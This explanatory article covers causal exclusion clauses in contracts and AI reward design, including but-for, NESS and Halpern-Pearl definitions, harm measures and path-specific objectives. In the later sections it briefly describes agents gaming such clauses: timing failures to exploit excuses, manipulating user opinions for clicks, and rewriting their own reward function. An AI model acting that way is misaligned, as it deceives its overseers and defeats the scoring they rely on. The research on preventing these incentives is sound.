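# Rewarding an AI agent "unless the outcome was caused by X": can exclusions that depend on causes be enforced?

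## What the rule says and why causes are hard to separate

A carve-out clause is a part of an objective, contract or law that excludes an outcome from reward, penalty or insurance cover when a named cause produced it. For example, a bonus scheme might pay for profit "unless by fraud", and a delivery contract might fine the carrier for lateness "unless a storm caused it". Fraud and the storm are the excluded causes. Lawyers and insurers have long worked with such clauses. They also matter for AI agents, which are programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal. Developers shape these agents by scoring the results of what they do, and the scores often need exceptions. But most results have several causes, so enforcing a clause that excludes one of them depends on how well someone can distinguish that cause from the rest.

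### The form of the clause

Write o for an outcome, r(o) for the reward the agent would normally get for it, and X for the excluded cause. The clause replaces r with a new reward r′:

- r′(o) = 0 if X caused o
- r′(o) = r(o) otherwise

Some other neutral value can stand in place of the 0.

People use this form for two different purposes. In "profit, unless by fraud", r(o) is positive and X is something the agent might do, so the clause cancels a gain made by forbidden means. In "a penalty for lateness, unless a storm caused it", r(o) is negative and X is external to the agent, so the clause cancels a loss. The sign of r(o) therefore determines which finding gives the agent a higher score. An agent that committed fraud and made a profit benefits from a finding that the fraud did not cause the profit, while one that delivered a parcel late benefits from a finding that a storm caused the delay.

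The choice of neutral value affects the agent's incentives. A reward of 0 for fraudulent profit removes the gain but adds no punishment, so an agent with no honest way to make money loses nothing by trying fraud, and gains whenever the clause fails to exclude the profit.

European air passenger law excuses airlines from paying compensation for some outside causes. Under *Regulation (EC) No 261/2004 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004), an airline that cancels a flight at short notice generally owes its passengers compensation of €250 to €600, unless it can prove that extraordinary circumstances caused the cancellation and that no reasonable measures would have avoided it. Airlines have exploited the vagueness of "extraordinary circumstances" to avoid paying, according to Heinz (2026), in *Air passenger rights reform*. Revised rules, which apply from mid-2027, add an open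 list of such circumstances, which includes war, natural disasters and adverse weather, according to the European Parliament's summary. The list settles only whether an event is of the right kind. Under the joint text of the revision, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an airline that points to a listed event must still prove that the event caused the disruption.

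The word "caused" limits the exception to outcomes that the bad means or bad luck actually produced. Most people want that limit, because they think an agent shouldn't be rewarded for using bad means or penalized for bad luck. A drafter could avoid the causal question by writing "no penalty on days with a storm", but that would also excuse a parcel that sat in the depot until evening after a morning storm had cleared. Similarly, "no bonus in any year with a fraud" would deny the agent a bonus even for the profit it made honestly.

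A rule might depend on causes for either of two reasons, and they imply different meanings of "cause". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes a long dispute over why the law requires causation. Legal economists see liability as a way to shape future behaviour, and on that view anything that raises the probability of harm might count as a cause. Others hold that justice requires people to answer for the harm they actually caused, so what matters is how the event came about. Someone who trains an AI agent shares the economists' purpose, since a reward signal exists to shape behaviour, but usually words the exclusion in terms of how the event came about.

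### The but-for test

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) distinguishes general causal claims (smoking causes lung cancer) from claims about particular events (the faulty brakes caused this accident). An exclusion that depends on causes requires claims about particular events. People can agree that storms delay parcels but disagree about whether a particular storm delayed a particular parcel.

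The standard test of causation is the but-for test, under which an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. It is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal law and in tort, the law of civil wrongs. The test is appealing because people care whether an act made a difference when they assign blame, and a defendant's act seems to have made no difference if the harm would have happened anyway.

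Applying the test means working out what would have happened otherwise, and a structural causal model is a convenient way to do this. The model has a set of variables and, for each variable that depends on others, an equation that gives its value in terms of theirs. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, the analyst replaces its equation with a fixed value, leaves the other equations alone, and solves the model again. X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome if both occurred and setting X to some other value x′ in the model removes the outcome.

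The test still requires judgment, because someone has to choose the equations and the replacement value x′. The encyclopedia's entry discusses a case in which a defendant had destroyed the life preserver on a tug and a crewman drowned. Applying the test means judging whether anyone would have thought to throw the preserver, and whether they would have thrown it far enough and in time. It also means choosing what replaces the defendant's act. The preserver might have been hanging ready on its hook, or heavy seas might already have carried it off. The test gives different answers under these two assumptions, and the facts of the case don't settle which one to use.

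### A late parcel

Even with the model fixed and every fact known, the test can go wrong. For example, a delivery agent gets +1 for a parcel on time, −4 for a late one, and 0 if a storm caused the lateness. The parcel should leave at 9:00 for a one-hour drive and is due by 11:00. The agent sends it out at 11:00, two hours late, and a storm closes the road from 9:00 until noon. Either event alone would have made the parcel late.

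Now compare two wordings that a drafter might well treat as the same rule. One is "−4 unless the storm caused it", the other "−4 only if the agent caused it". With the but-for test as the meaning of "caused", they give these scores:

| Parcel leaves | Road | Parcel arrives | "−4 unless the storm caused it" | "−4 only if the agent caused it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | open | 10:00 | +1 | +1 |
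| 11:00 | open | 12:00 | −4 | −4 |
| 9:00 | closed until noon | 13:00 | 0 | 0 |
| 11:00 | closed until noon | 13:00 | −4 | 0 |

The two wordings give the same score unless the storm and the agent's delay both occur. Without the storm, the parcel would still arrive at 12:00, an hour late. The storm therefore fails the but-for test, the excuse does not apply, and the penalty is 4. Without the agent's delay, the parcel would still have to wait for the road and arrive at 13:00. The delay therefore also fails the test, and under the other wording there is no penalty. By this test neither one caused the lateness, so the score depends on which result the drafter made the default.

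If D is the agent's delay, S is the storm and L is lateness (each 1 if it occurs and 0 if not), then L = max(D, S), meaning that either the delay or the storm is enough to cause lateness. The same equation describes Halpern's textbook example, in which an arsonist drops a match, lightning strikes, and either would have burned the forest down. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) explains that the failure occurs in general because changing any one of the candidate causes does not change the outcome.

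A smaller delay reverses the scores. Suppose the agent leaves half an hour late, at 9:30, and the storm closes a bridge beside the depot at 9:15. A punctual parcel would have crossed in time, and in good weather a parcel half an hour late would have arrived at 10:30 and met the deadline. The parcel now misses the deadline only if both events occur, L = min(D, S), so both pass the test. The agent scores 0 under "−4 unless the storm caused it" and −4 under "−4 only if the agent caused it". The first wording therefore penalizes only the two-hour delay and the second penalizes only the half-hour delay, which a drafter is unlikely to have intended.

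Courts do not strictly apply the test in these cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on law, a defendant whose act was sufficient for the harm is almost always liable, even when a natural event such as an avalanche would also have been sufficient. By that rule, the agent with the two-hour delay would be liable. Another fix is to describe the outcome more precisely, and ask what caused the parcel to arrive at exactly 13:00 instead of what caused it to be late. Without the storm the parcel would have come at 12:00, so the storm now counts as a cause, while the agent's delay still does not. This gives an answer, but if an event is described precisely enough, nearly everything becomes a cause of it.

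Dividing the delay between its causes does not always help either. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2017) ruled on a flight delayed partly by a collision with a bird, which excuses the airline, and partly by a technical problem, which does not. It held that the delay due to the bird must be subtracted from the total. This works well when the delays follow one another and each has its own length, but the parcel's delays overlap. The parcel arrived two hours late. The storm alone would have caused both hours, so subtracting them leaves nothing to charge. But the agent had already made one hour of lateness certain and the storm added only one more, so subtracting that hour leaves one to charge and a penalty of 4. The ruling, at least as a bare rule of subtraction, does not settle whether to subtract one hour or two.

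### Overtaken causes and omissions

Sometimes two events would each be enough to produce an outcome, but one does so first. In the standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through where the bottle stood. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers, so her throw fails the but-for test. Yet hardly anyone doubts that Suzy, not Billy, broke the bottle.

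The delivery agent is in Suzy's position if it mislays the parcel at 9 a.m. on the day of the three-hour closure and finds it at 5 p.m. The storm does not delay the parcel, because the parcel is never on the road. But without the agent's mistake, the storm would have made the parcel late anyway, so under "−4 only if the agent caused it" the agent receives no penalty for losing the parcel all day. Courts, by contrast, assign liability to the cause that took effect first and none to the cause it preempted.

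A model can represent the difference only if it has the right variables. If it includes only the two throws and the shattering, the equation for the bottle is "Suzy throws or Billy throws". Halpern points out that this has the same form as the equation for a forest fire with two sufficient causes. To represent the order of events, the modeller must add variables for whose rock hits, with an equation under which Billy's rock hits only if Suzy's does not. The simple but-for test still fails with these variables, and the definitions that use them to single out Suzy go well beyond that test.

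The main problem with omissions is that too many of them count as causes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), flowers die while their owner is on holiday. They would have lived if the gardener had watered them, or if the Queen had. Both omissions pass the but-for test, but many people will name only the gardener's as a cause. One explanation is that watering the flowers was the gardener's job, or at least his habit, and never the Queen's. If so, singling out the gardener's omission depends on a norm about who ought to do what, which the equations alone do not provide.

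This matters for the parcel, because "the agent delayed it" and "the agent failed to send it" can describe the same events. The entry on law reports that courts mostly impose liability when several acts were each sufficient for the harm, but mostly do not when the causes were omissions. An agent's score could then depend on which description is used.

### Causes at a distance

There is also no obvious point at which to stop tracing causes back. Timber in Scotland and Henry VIII's obesity were probably both necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada, so both caused it on the but-for test. This isn't a problem in ordinary conversation, because people mention only the causes that interest them, but the clause "unless the agent caused it" doesn't limit which causes count.

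In *overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner illustrates the difficulty by listing ways to cause a small forest fire in California. A person could light it in plain view, deliberately persuade someone else to light it, or incite someone unintentionally, though perhaps predictably. They could also start a moderately complicated chain of events that ends with someone being convinced to light it, or do something trivial that eventually leads to the fire through the butterfly effect.

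All five pass the but-for test. Turner doubts that, taken literally, they differ much in responsibility, because in each case there is a fire with the act and none without it. Turner suggests that the later items feel different because of uncertainty, since people treat effects they could not foresee as outside their control. That is somewhat reassuring when the actor is a person with ordinary foresight, but less so when it is a machine that may predict consequences far better than the people who score it.

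An agent's acts combine with other people's choices and with chance, so the agent is part of the causal history of a great many outcomes. This is causal entanglement. If a clause against starting fires covers only the agent's direct acts, it misses an agent that talks someone else into starting one. But if the clause covers every outcome the agent contributed to, the agent is responsible for almost everything that happens near it. Lawyers draw a line between these extremes with the doctrine of proximate cause, which picks out from the many but-for causes those that the law treats as responsible, but they have no precise general definition of it.

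People have taken several approaches to keeping or replacing such clauses. Some philosophers and computer scientists look for an exact definition of cause that matches firm intuitions about bottles and fires and that software can apply. Some AI researchers would build the exclusion into training, so that the agent's objective counts only effects that reach the reward by permitted routes. Others would penalize the agent for its side effects, measured against what would have happened if, for example, it had done nothing. Courts and insurers argue about causes after a loss, and an agent's overseers could do the same. Another option is to replace the causal test with rules that anyone can apply without knowing what caused what.

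Much of the disagreement is about two questions. Can an agent optimising under the clause arrange the causes in its own favour, for example by sending parcels out late whenever a storm is forecast? And can anyone establish the cause afterwards, when nobody observed what would have happened otherwise?

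## The case for an exact definition of cause

The but-for test cannot handle the agent's two-hour delay because it tests one change at a time. People who favour an exact definition think this is a fault in the formula, since anyone can see that the storm and the delay both contributed to the lateness. With a better formula, a drafter could write the definition into the clause, attach a causal model, and use a program to determine whether the excluded cause produced the outcome. The parties would then need to argue only about the facts.

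The best evidence that cause can be defined exactly is that tort theorists and computer scientists have each produced an exact definition, and their definitions agree on most of the standard cases.

### The NESS test

The lawyers' formula is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed the idea in 1959, and the legal scholar Richard Wright removed their restrictions and made it a general test of causation, beginning with *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). Most scholars think Wright's version improves on the original, according to Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*. Under the test as given in Wright (2001), *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, a condition contributed to a result if and only if it belonged to a set of existing conditions that was sufficient for the result and would not have been sufficient without it.

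A condition passes the test if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together enough to produce the result, but would not have been enough without that condition. The storm passes the test because a road closed until noon, an hour's drive and an 11:00 deadline are together enough to make the parcel late, but are not enough without the closure. The agent's delay also passes, as part of a set that includes the 11:00 departure but not the storm.

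The test also covers causes that were neither necessary nor enough by themselves. Wright discusses a 1904 New York case in which 26 mill owners each put a trivial amount of sewage into a creek, and the combined stench made the plaintiff's land useless. No single discharge made a difference, but the court held that all the owners together had caused the injury. Under NESS, a discharge is a cause if it belongs to some group of discharges that was enough to cause the injury but would not have been enough without it.

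Overtaken causes are harder to handle. Suppose one fire burns a house down before a second fire arrives. Wright answers that a sufficient set must include everything the causal law requires, and a fire can destroy a house only if the house is still standing when the fire arrives. The second fire never met that condition. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, objects that the test doesn't define "sufficient". In one example, Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots Pamela dead before the poison works. Anyone who drinks lethal poison will die, either of the poison or of something quicker, so the poisoning seems to pass the test. Wright would add the condition that Pamela was alive when the poison took effect. Halpern asks where such additions stop, since one could also add that she had no immunity and that nobody gave her an antidote.

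### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, define causes only relative to a structural causal model, so the equations settle what is enough for what. In their definition, X = x can be one event or several taken together, and it is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and the outcome both happened.
- AC2: the outcome depends on X, possibly after some adjustment to the other variables.
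- AC3: X = x contains nothing superfluous, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions. Without this, "dropping a match and sneezing" could be a cause of a fire.

AC2 almost entirely determines what counts as a cause, and it is the only condition that differs between the three versions of the definition, from 2001, 2005 and 2015.

In the 2001 version, AC2 has two parts. First, the analyst may set some of the other variables to values they did not actually have, and changing X must then prevent the outcome. This part alone would count too many things as causes, including Billy in the case of the broken bottle. The second part therefore returns X to its actual value, keeps the analyst's other changes, and requires the outcome to occur again, even if the analyst resets any of the remaining variables to their actual values.

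The 2001 version was still too permissive. Suppose a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots C's own gun. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. The 2001 version counts A's loading as a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if B had shot and C had not. The 2005 version therefore requires that, with the candidate cause present, the outcome still occurs even when the analyst makes only some of the hypothetical changes. If C's shot is removed and B still doesn't shoot, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so A's loading no longer counts as a cause.

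Halpern's 2015 version allows the analyst to hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. AC2 then requires a set of variables W, with actual values w, and an alternative value x′, such that setting X to x′ while holding W at w removes the outcome. If W is empty, this is the but-for test. The second part of AC2 becomes unnecessary, because returning X to its actual value restores what happened.

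The restriction matters for agents that someone pays to prevent losses. Suppose an assassin decides against poisoning a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. Under the first two versions, the antidote caused the victim to survive, because survival would have depended on it if there had been poison. Under the 2015 version it did not, since nobody actually added poison and the victim would have lived without it. (The antidote and the assassin's restraint together do form a cause.)

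### The standard cases

The definitions give these causes in three cases that trouble the but-for test:

| Case | But-for | NESS | Halpern-Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | Halpern-Pearl, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A match and lightning, either enough to burn the forest | neither | each | each | only the two together |
| Suzy's rock hits the bottle before Billy's | neither | Suzy's throw | Suzy's throw | Suzy's throw |
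| A patient's doctor forgets a treatment that any of 99 colleagues could have given | all 100 omissions | all 100, if omissions can be in the set | all 100, if the model includes them | all 100, if the model includes them |

In the first case, the earlier versions let the analyst remove either the match or the lightning, and the fire then depends on the other. The 2015 version does not allow this, so each event is only "part of a cause".

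In the Suzy and Billy example, the model needs variables for whether each rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock did not hit it. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. No similar test makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock hits whether or not he throws.

The case of the parcel that the agent mislaid all day has the same structure. The closed road never delayed the parcel, because it never left the depot. If we hold fixed that the road never delayed it, the parcel would have arrived on time without the agent's mistake, so the mistake caused the lateness and the storm did not. The exact definitions therefore correctly give the agent −4 under both "−4 unless the storm caused it" and "−4 only if the agent caused it", whereas the but-for test would not penalize it under the second wording.

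The definitions disagree about the two-hour delay. Under NESS and the earlier Halpern-Pearl versions, the storm and the delay are both causes, so the agent scores 0 under the first wording and −4 under the second. Under the 2015 version, neither is a cause by itself, so the agent scores −4 under the first wording and 0 under the second. An exact definition therefore gives the drafter a reliable list of causes, but the drafter must still specify what happens when the list includes both the excluded cause and another one, and whether "part of a cause" counts.

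NESS removes one oddity about omissions, since an agent's score could otherwise depend on whether we say it "delayed the parcel" or "failed to send it". In Wright's example, a chain can hold 200 pounds until Bob neglects it and a rusty link lowers the limit to 150. Carol then hangs 220 pounds on it, and it breaks. The *Restatement*, an influential American summary of tort law, recognised two sufficient causes only if both were "actively operating" forces, so neither the rust nor the extra weight would count as a cause. Under NESS both count, even though Bob's contribution was a failure to act.

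The two traditions use different terms but may be close in substance. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) restates NESS in terms of causal models and gives conditions under which it is equivalent to the Halpern-Pearl definition. Those conditions hold in every example that Halpern and Pearl had considered.

### Degrees of responsibility

A list of causes doesn't distinguish a deciding vote from one vote in a huge majority. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore define a degree of responsibility, building on the 2001 version. If an event is not a cause, its degree is 0. Otherwise its degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the event. In a 6–5 election, every vote for the winner is decisive, so k = 0 and each has degree 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other voters must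 switch before any one vote is decisive, so each has degree 1/6.

In an example from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, which the UK Supreme Court later used in an insurance case, 20 people push a bus over a cliff when 14 would have been enough. No single push was necessary or sufficient, so no push is a cause under the but-for test. *Unnecessary and Insufficient Factual Causes* (2023) points out that courts have long accepted causes of this kind. Under NESS, each push is a cause because it belongs to a group of exactly 14. Under the 2015 definition, each group of seven pushers is a cause, because the bus stays on the cliff only if at least seven people drop out. For any one pusher, six others must drop out before that person's push is decisive, so k = 6 and the degree of responsibility is 1/7.

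Twenty degrees of 1/7 add up to 20/7, or almost 3. In general, if n people push and t are needed, each has degree 1/(n − t + 1), and the total is 1 only if one person could have done it alone. The total can exceed 1 because the degree measures how close one person's act was to being decisive, not that person's share of a whole, and several people's acts can be decisive at once. If exactly 14 people push, for example, each has degree 1 and the total is 14.

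This limits how a scheme can use the degrees to share out a reward or a loss. If each of the 20 pushers paid 1/7 of the price of the bus, the owner would collect almost three times its value. Dividing each degree by the total fixes the sum and gives each pusher 1/20, but it loses some information. If a match and lightning start a fire, each has degree 1/2 when either was enough and degree 1 when the fire needed both, but after the division each has a share of 1/2 in both cases. A developer scoring AI agents doesn't need the penalties to add up to a fixed total, and could multiply each agent's penalty by its raw degree.

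Even then, the results can look strange, because worse conduct can receive a smaller penalty. The delivery agent's two-hour delay has degree 1/2, because the storm would have to be removed before the delay made a difference, so the penalty would be 2. The half-hour delay, which made the parcel late only in combination with the closed bridge, has degree 1 and a penalty of 4.

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given a particular state of knowledge. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet bears all the responsibility for the prisoner's death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. The state of knowledge can be what the agent believed or what it should have found out. A drafter who wants to excuse unforeseeable results could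 use blame instead of responsibility, but would have to choose between these two standards.

### From cause to harm

Some clauses are really about harm, such as "no bonus for profit that harmed a customer". Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, build a definition of harm on the 2015 definition of cause. They assign each outcome a utility, usually for the person affected, and add a default utility d, which serves as the standard for that person's treatment. An event harms the person if it meets two conditions:

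- H1: the utility of the actual outcome is below d.
- H2: the event, rather than some alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

"Strict" harm has a third condition, H3, which is that the alternative would not have led to something even worse.

H1 separates harming someone from failing to benefit them. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. A customer might likewise prefer a parcel at 10:00 to one at 10:50, but if the 11:00 deadline sets the default, delivery at 10:50 does no harm. H2 uses actual cause instead of the but-for test, so an agent that mislays a parcel harms the customer even if a storm would have delayed it anyway.

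The definition can also be used to measure the amount of harm. *Quantifying Harm*, by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, defines this amount as the utility of the default or the alternative outcome, whichever is lower, minus the utility of the actual outcome. Suppose a $20 tip is customary, but Alice has only $5 and no way to get more. If she tips $5 she does no harm, and if she tips $1 the harm is the missing $4. A penalty based on this measure penalizes an agent only for falling short of what it could have done.

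A drafter who words the clause in terms of harm therefore has to state what the affected person was due and what else the agent could have done. The word "caused" makes neither explicit. Wording the clause this way does not help with the two-hour delay, though, because under the 2015 definition the delay alone did not cause the lateness, so the delay alone did no harm.

The choice of default can determine which option counts as less harmful. For example, medication might keep a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery restores full health at a utility of 1 but kills with some probability p below one half. If the default is full health, the expected harm is 0.5 for the medication and p for the surgery, so surgery is less harmful. If the patient has got used to the medication and the default is 0.5, the medication does no harm and the surgery has an expected harm of 0.5p. Beckers and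 colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage because it shows exactly what people disagree about.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, propose a rival definition that compares what the agent did with a default action instead of a default utility. They object that an action can be an actual cause of a bad outcome without being harmful, and that the test for strict harm in effect picks whichever comparison makes the action look worst. Beckers and colleagues reply that comparing with a default action excuses too much. If a doctor prescribes the standard drug and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction, the doctor has harmed the patient, but under the rival definition there is no harm because the prescription was the default action.

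The two definitions can give very different figures for harm. Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% of patients recover with either. According to Beckers and colleagues, the first treatment harms nobody and the second harms 10% of patients under the rival definition, compared with 16% and 20% under their own. The first treatment does less harm under both definitions, but an agent penalised for each patient harmed would face very different penalties depending on which definition the clause used.

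### The choice of model

The most serious objection to exact definitions is that the result depends on which variables the modeller includes. In the two-hour delay example, a modeller could add a variable for "the agent delayed and there was no storm", so that the parcel is late if there was a storm or the new variable is true. The model still predicts the same arrival for every combination of storm and delay, but under all three Halpern-Pearl versions the storm is now the only cause, and the agent scores 0 under both wordings. If the modeller instead adds "there was a storm and the agent did not delay", the delay becomes the only cause and the agent scores −4 under both. Halpern shows the same effect with the forest fire and thinks it is appropriate, because a modeller who adds only one such variable has chosen to care only about whether one of the causes was involved.

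Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on which values a variable could have taken. Suppose it takes 14 units of effluent to cause an injury, and one factory discharges 15 while another discharges 13. Under the 2005 version, the second factory is a cause if the first could have discharged 4 units, but not if the first could only have discharged 15 or none.

Beckers and colleagues describe a similar dispute about a self-driving car. The car detects a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. Its designers assumed that a driver needs ten seconds to take over, so they gave the car only two options, hitting the fence or doing nothing. In a model with only those options, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would have injured him more. Bob says he could have avoided both obstacles if the car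 had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes alerting him as a third option, the car strictly harmed him.

Halpern replies that the choice of model is the right thing to argue about. People who disagree about causes often disagree about how the world works or which parts of it matter, and they have to state those disagreements to build a formal model. The reply is stronger for a clause than for a lawsuit, because the parties can agree on the model before anything has gone wrong. But a program can only identify causes among the variables in its model. Suppose the delivery contract's model includes storms and late departures, and then a strike closes the depot. The program cannot identify the strike as a cause until someone changes the model, and by then both sides know which change would help them.

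### What counts as normal

Omissions raise a different problem. If none of 100 doctors treats a patient, and only one of them was assigned to him, few people would say that all 100 caused his illness to continue. One solution is to leave the other 99 out of the model. Another is to rank possible situations by how normal they are, and to require that the imagined situation used to test for causation be at least as normal as the actual one. Doctors normally treat the patients assigned to them and not other doctors' patients, so only the assigned doctor's omission counts as a cause.

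This gives the intuitive answer, but it brings values back into a definition meant to replace arguments about values with calculation. Halpern admits that it may also give too much freedom to the modeller, who can defeat any claim of causation by ranking the actual situation as more normal than every situation that would support the claim. The reply is that the ranking need not be arbitrary, because it can draw on statistics, moral rules and conventions, and law supplies many of the standards. For example, if a seat belt breaks in a fatal crash, its strength counts as a cause of death if it was below the legal minimum, but otherwise the blame falls on the circumstances of the accident. The parties to a contract can likewise specify whose job it is to check the forecast.

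Wright would keep norms out of the definition of cause. Whether something contributed to a result is then a factual question, separate from how far the law should hold someone responsible for it. A drafter could do the same by writing "unless X caused it and X was a breach of duty", but someone would still have to specify the duties.

### The cost of computing the answer

Deciding whether something is an actual cause can take a great deal of computation. The usual benchmark is NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. The NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, and nobody knows a method that solves all of them quickly. Σ₂ᴾ is the next level up. A problem in D₁ᴾ combines a question in NP with one for which it is easy to check a proof that the answer is no, and D₂ᴾ does the same one level higher. Halpern and Chockler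 and Halpern report these results, some of them from other researchers:

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is it a cause? (2001 version) | Σ₂ᴾ-complete; NP-complete if every variable has two values |
| Is it a cause? (2005 version) | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| Is it a cause? (2015 version) | D₁ᴾ-complete; NP-complete for a single event |
| What is its degree of responsibility? (2001 version) | FP^(Σ₂ᴾ[log n])-complete; FP^(NP[log n])-complete if every variable has two values |

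The last row means that a fast program could find the degree if it could ask a solver for Σ₂ᴾ or NP a small number of questions, which grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. Deciding whether there was harm is at least as hard as deciding causation under the 2015 version.

Beckers and colleagues don't expect this to matter much in practice, because models of harm will usually have few variables and a computer can check every possibility. Their argument is convincing for the parcel example. With 20 other variables, there are about a million sets of variables to hold fixed, which a computer can check easily, but with 60 there are about 10¹⁸. Good solvers often do much better than these worst cases. Still, a model with a variable for every step of an AI agent's long task could easily have hundreds, so someone would have to simplify it first, and the simplification could change the result.

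### Cases that still go wrong

No definition matches everyone's intuitions. Researchers revised the Halpern-Pearl definition twice after finding counterexamples. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and aims only to show that the latest version is useful. Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, note that the structural-equation approach fails on some examples, and list several alternatives. They define cause for systems that change continuously, such as a reactor whose core heats up after a pipe breaks, and prove that their definition is equivalent to a modified but-for test, which removes the supposed cause and the actions it preempted, then checks whether the effect still follows.

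An exact definition of cause doesn't need to satisfy every intuition, as long as the mismatches are harmless. Contracts often define ordinary words in unusual ways, and this works when both parties know the definition in advance. But some mismatches reward what the drafter meant to exclude. In another version of the poisoning story, the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has already added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. All three Halpern-Pearl definitions count the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival, so a clause that rewards preventing deaths would reward the bodyguard for neutralising a threat that the antidote itself had prompted. Halpern avoids this by excluding the comparison with a world where the assassin poisons coffee that contains no antidote, because such a world is abnormal. The definition then gives the right answer, but only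 because it relies on the ranking of what is normal.

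## The case for training the agent on permitted causal routes only

Even an exact definition of cause applies only after the agent has acted, and the result can depend on which variables the causal model includes. Some AI researchers would instead change the training objective so that the agent gets no credit for what it achieves through the excluded cause. If fraud never raises an agent's score, the agent has no reason to commit it, and nobody has to work out afterwards whether fraud produced the profit.

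Researchers developed most of the theory between 2017 and 2022 and tested it in small simulations. Since 2025 they have begun to apply it to language models.

### Control incentives

The approach starts from a causal influence diagram, which maps what an agent's decision can affect. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses diagrams with nodes for the agent's decision, the utility the agent maximises, and every other relevant variable. Arrows into the decision show what the agent knows when it decides, and all other arrows show that one variable directly affects another. The diagram is based on a structural causal model in which the decision has no equation until the agent adopts a policy, a rule for choosing actions.

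Their main example is a system that recommends posts and earns a point for each click. The choice of post affects clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. It also affects the user's opinions, which affect clicks too. The designers want the system to suit the user's interests, but not to change the user's opinions so that clicks become easier to predict.

An agent has a control incentive over a variable X if it could score higher by influencing X. To define this exactly, let U be the agent's utility and let X_d be the value X would take if the decision were d. Now give X the value X_d and leave the decision's other effects as they are. There is a control incentive over X if, under every optimal policy, some d makes the expected utility differ from what it actually is:

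E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U]

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to the utility. In other words, the agent must be able to change X, and changing X must be able to affect its utility. In the example, the user's opinions lie on such a path. The remedy is to reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original tastes, so that the user's actual opinions no longer affect the score.

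The rule is most useful for ruling out incentives, because a missing path proves that an incentive is absent, while an existing path shows only that one is possible (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*). The same rule applies to intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility.

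In the parcel example, no path runs from the departure time to the storm, so the agent has no control incentive over the weather. But the clause "unless the storm caused it" adds another variable, the finding about what caused the lateness. The departure time affects that finding, and the finding affects the score, so a clause that someone applies afterwards can create a control incentive over the finding.

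### Delicate state

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the remedy for the recommender to a wide class of problems. It divides the state of the world into a delicate part, which the agent should not use as a means to an end, and a robust part, which it may use freely. The delicate part is both hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate action.

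It may be unethical to rank political views and have software promote the better ones. Other difficulties are practical, since an agent that can rewrite its own reward function can remove the penalty for doing so, or legal, since deliberately moving the price of an asset may be market manipulation. Designers may also want to separate roles, much as judges apply the law without regard to the political consequences.

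The method only stops rewarding the agent for changes that pass through the delicate state. It does not train the agent to leave that state alone, as a side-effect penalty would.

### The path-specific objective

Write S for the robust state and Z for the delicate state, both of which change over several time steps. An ordinary agent chooses the action a with the highest expected total reward, given how both S and Z respond to a. The path-specific objective scores the action differently:

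1. Assume that the agent's later actions follow the policy it currently expects to use, so that only the present action is left to choose.
2. Pick a default action ā for comparison.
3. Work out Z(ā), the course the delicate state would take if the agent chose ā.
4. Calculate the total reward if the agent takes a and the robust state responds to it, but the delicate state follows Z(ā).

Let U(a, z) be the total reward when the agent takes action a and the delicate state follows the course z. An ordinary agent maximises the expected value of U(a, Z(a)), while a path-specific agent maximises the expected value of U(a, Z(ā)).

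This comes from Judea Pearl's idea of a path-specific effect, which is the difference an action makes when its influence travels only along chosen arrows. Here that effect is U(a, Z(ā)) − U(ā, Z(ā)). The subtracted term doesn't depend on a, so dropping it doesn't change which action is best. In the diagram, the objective removes every arrow into the later delicate state from the action or the robust state. No path then runs from the action through Z to the reward, so the agent has no control incentive over Z.

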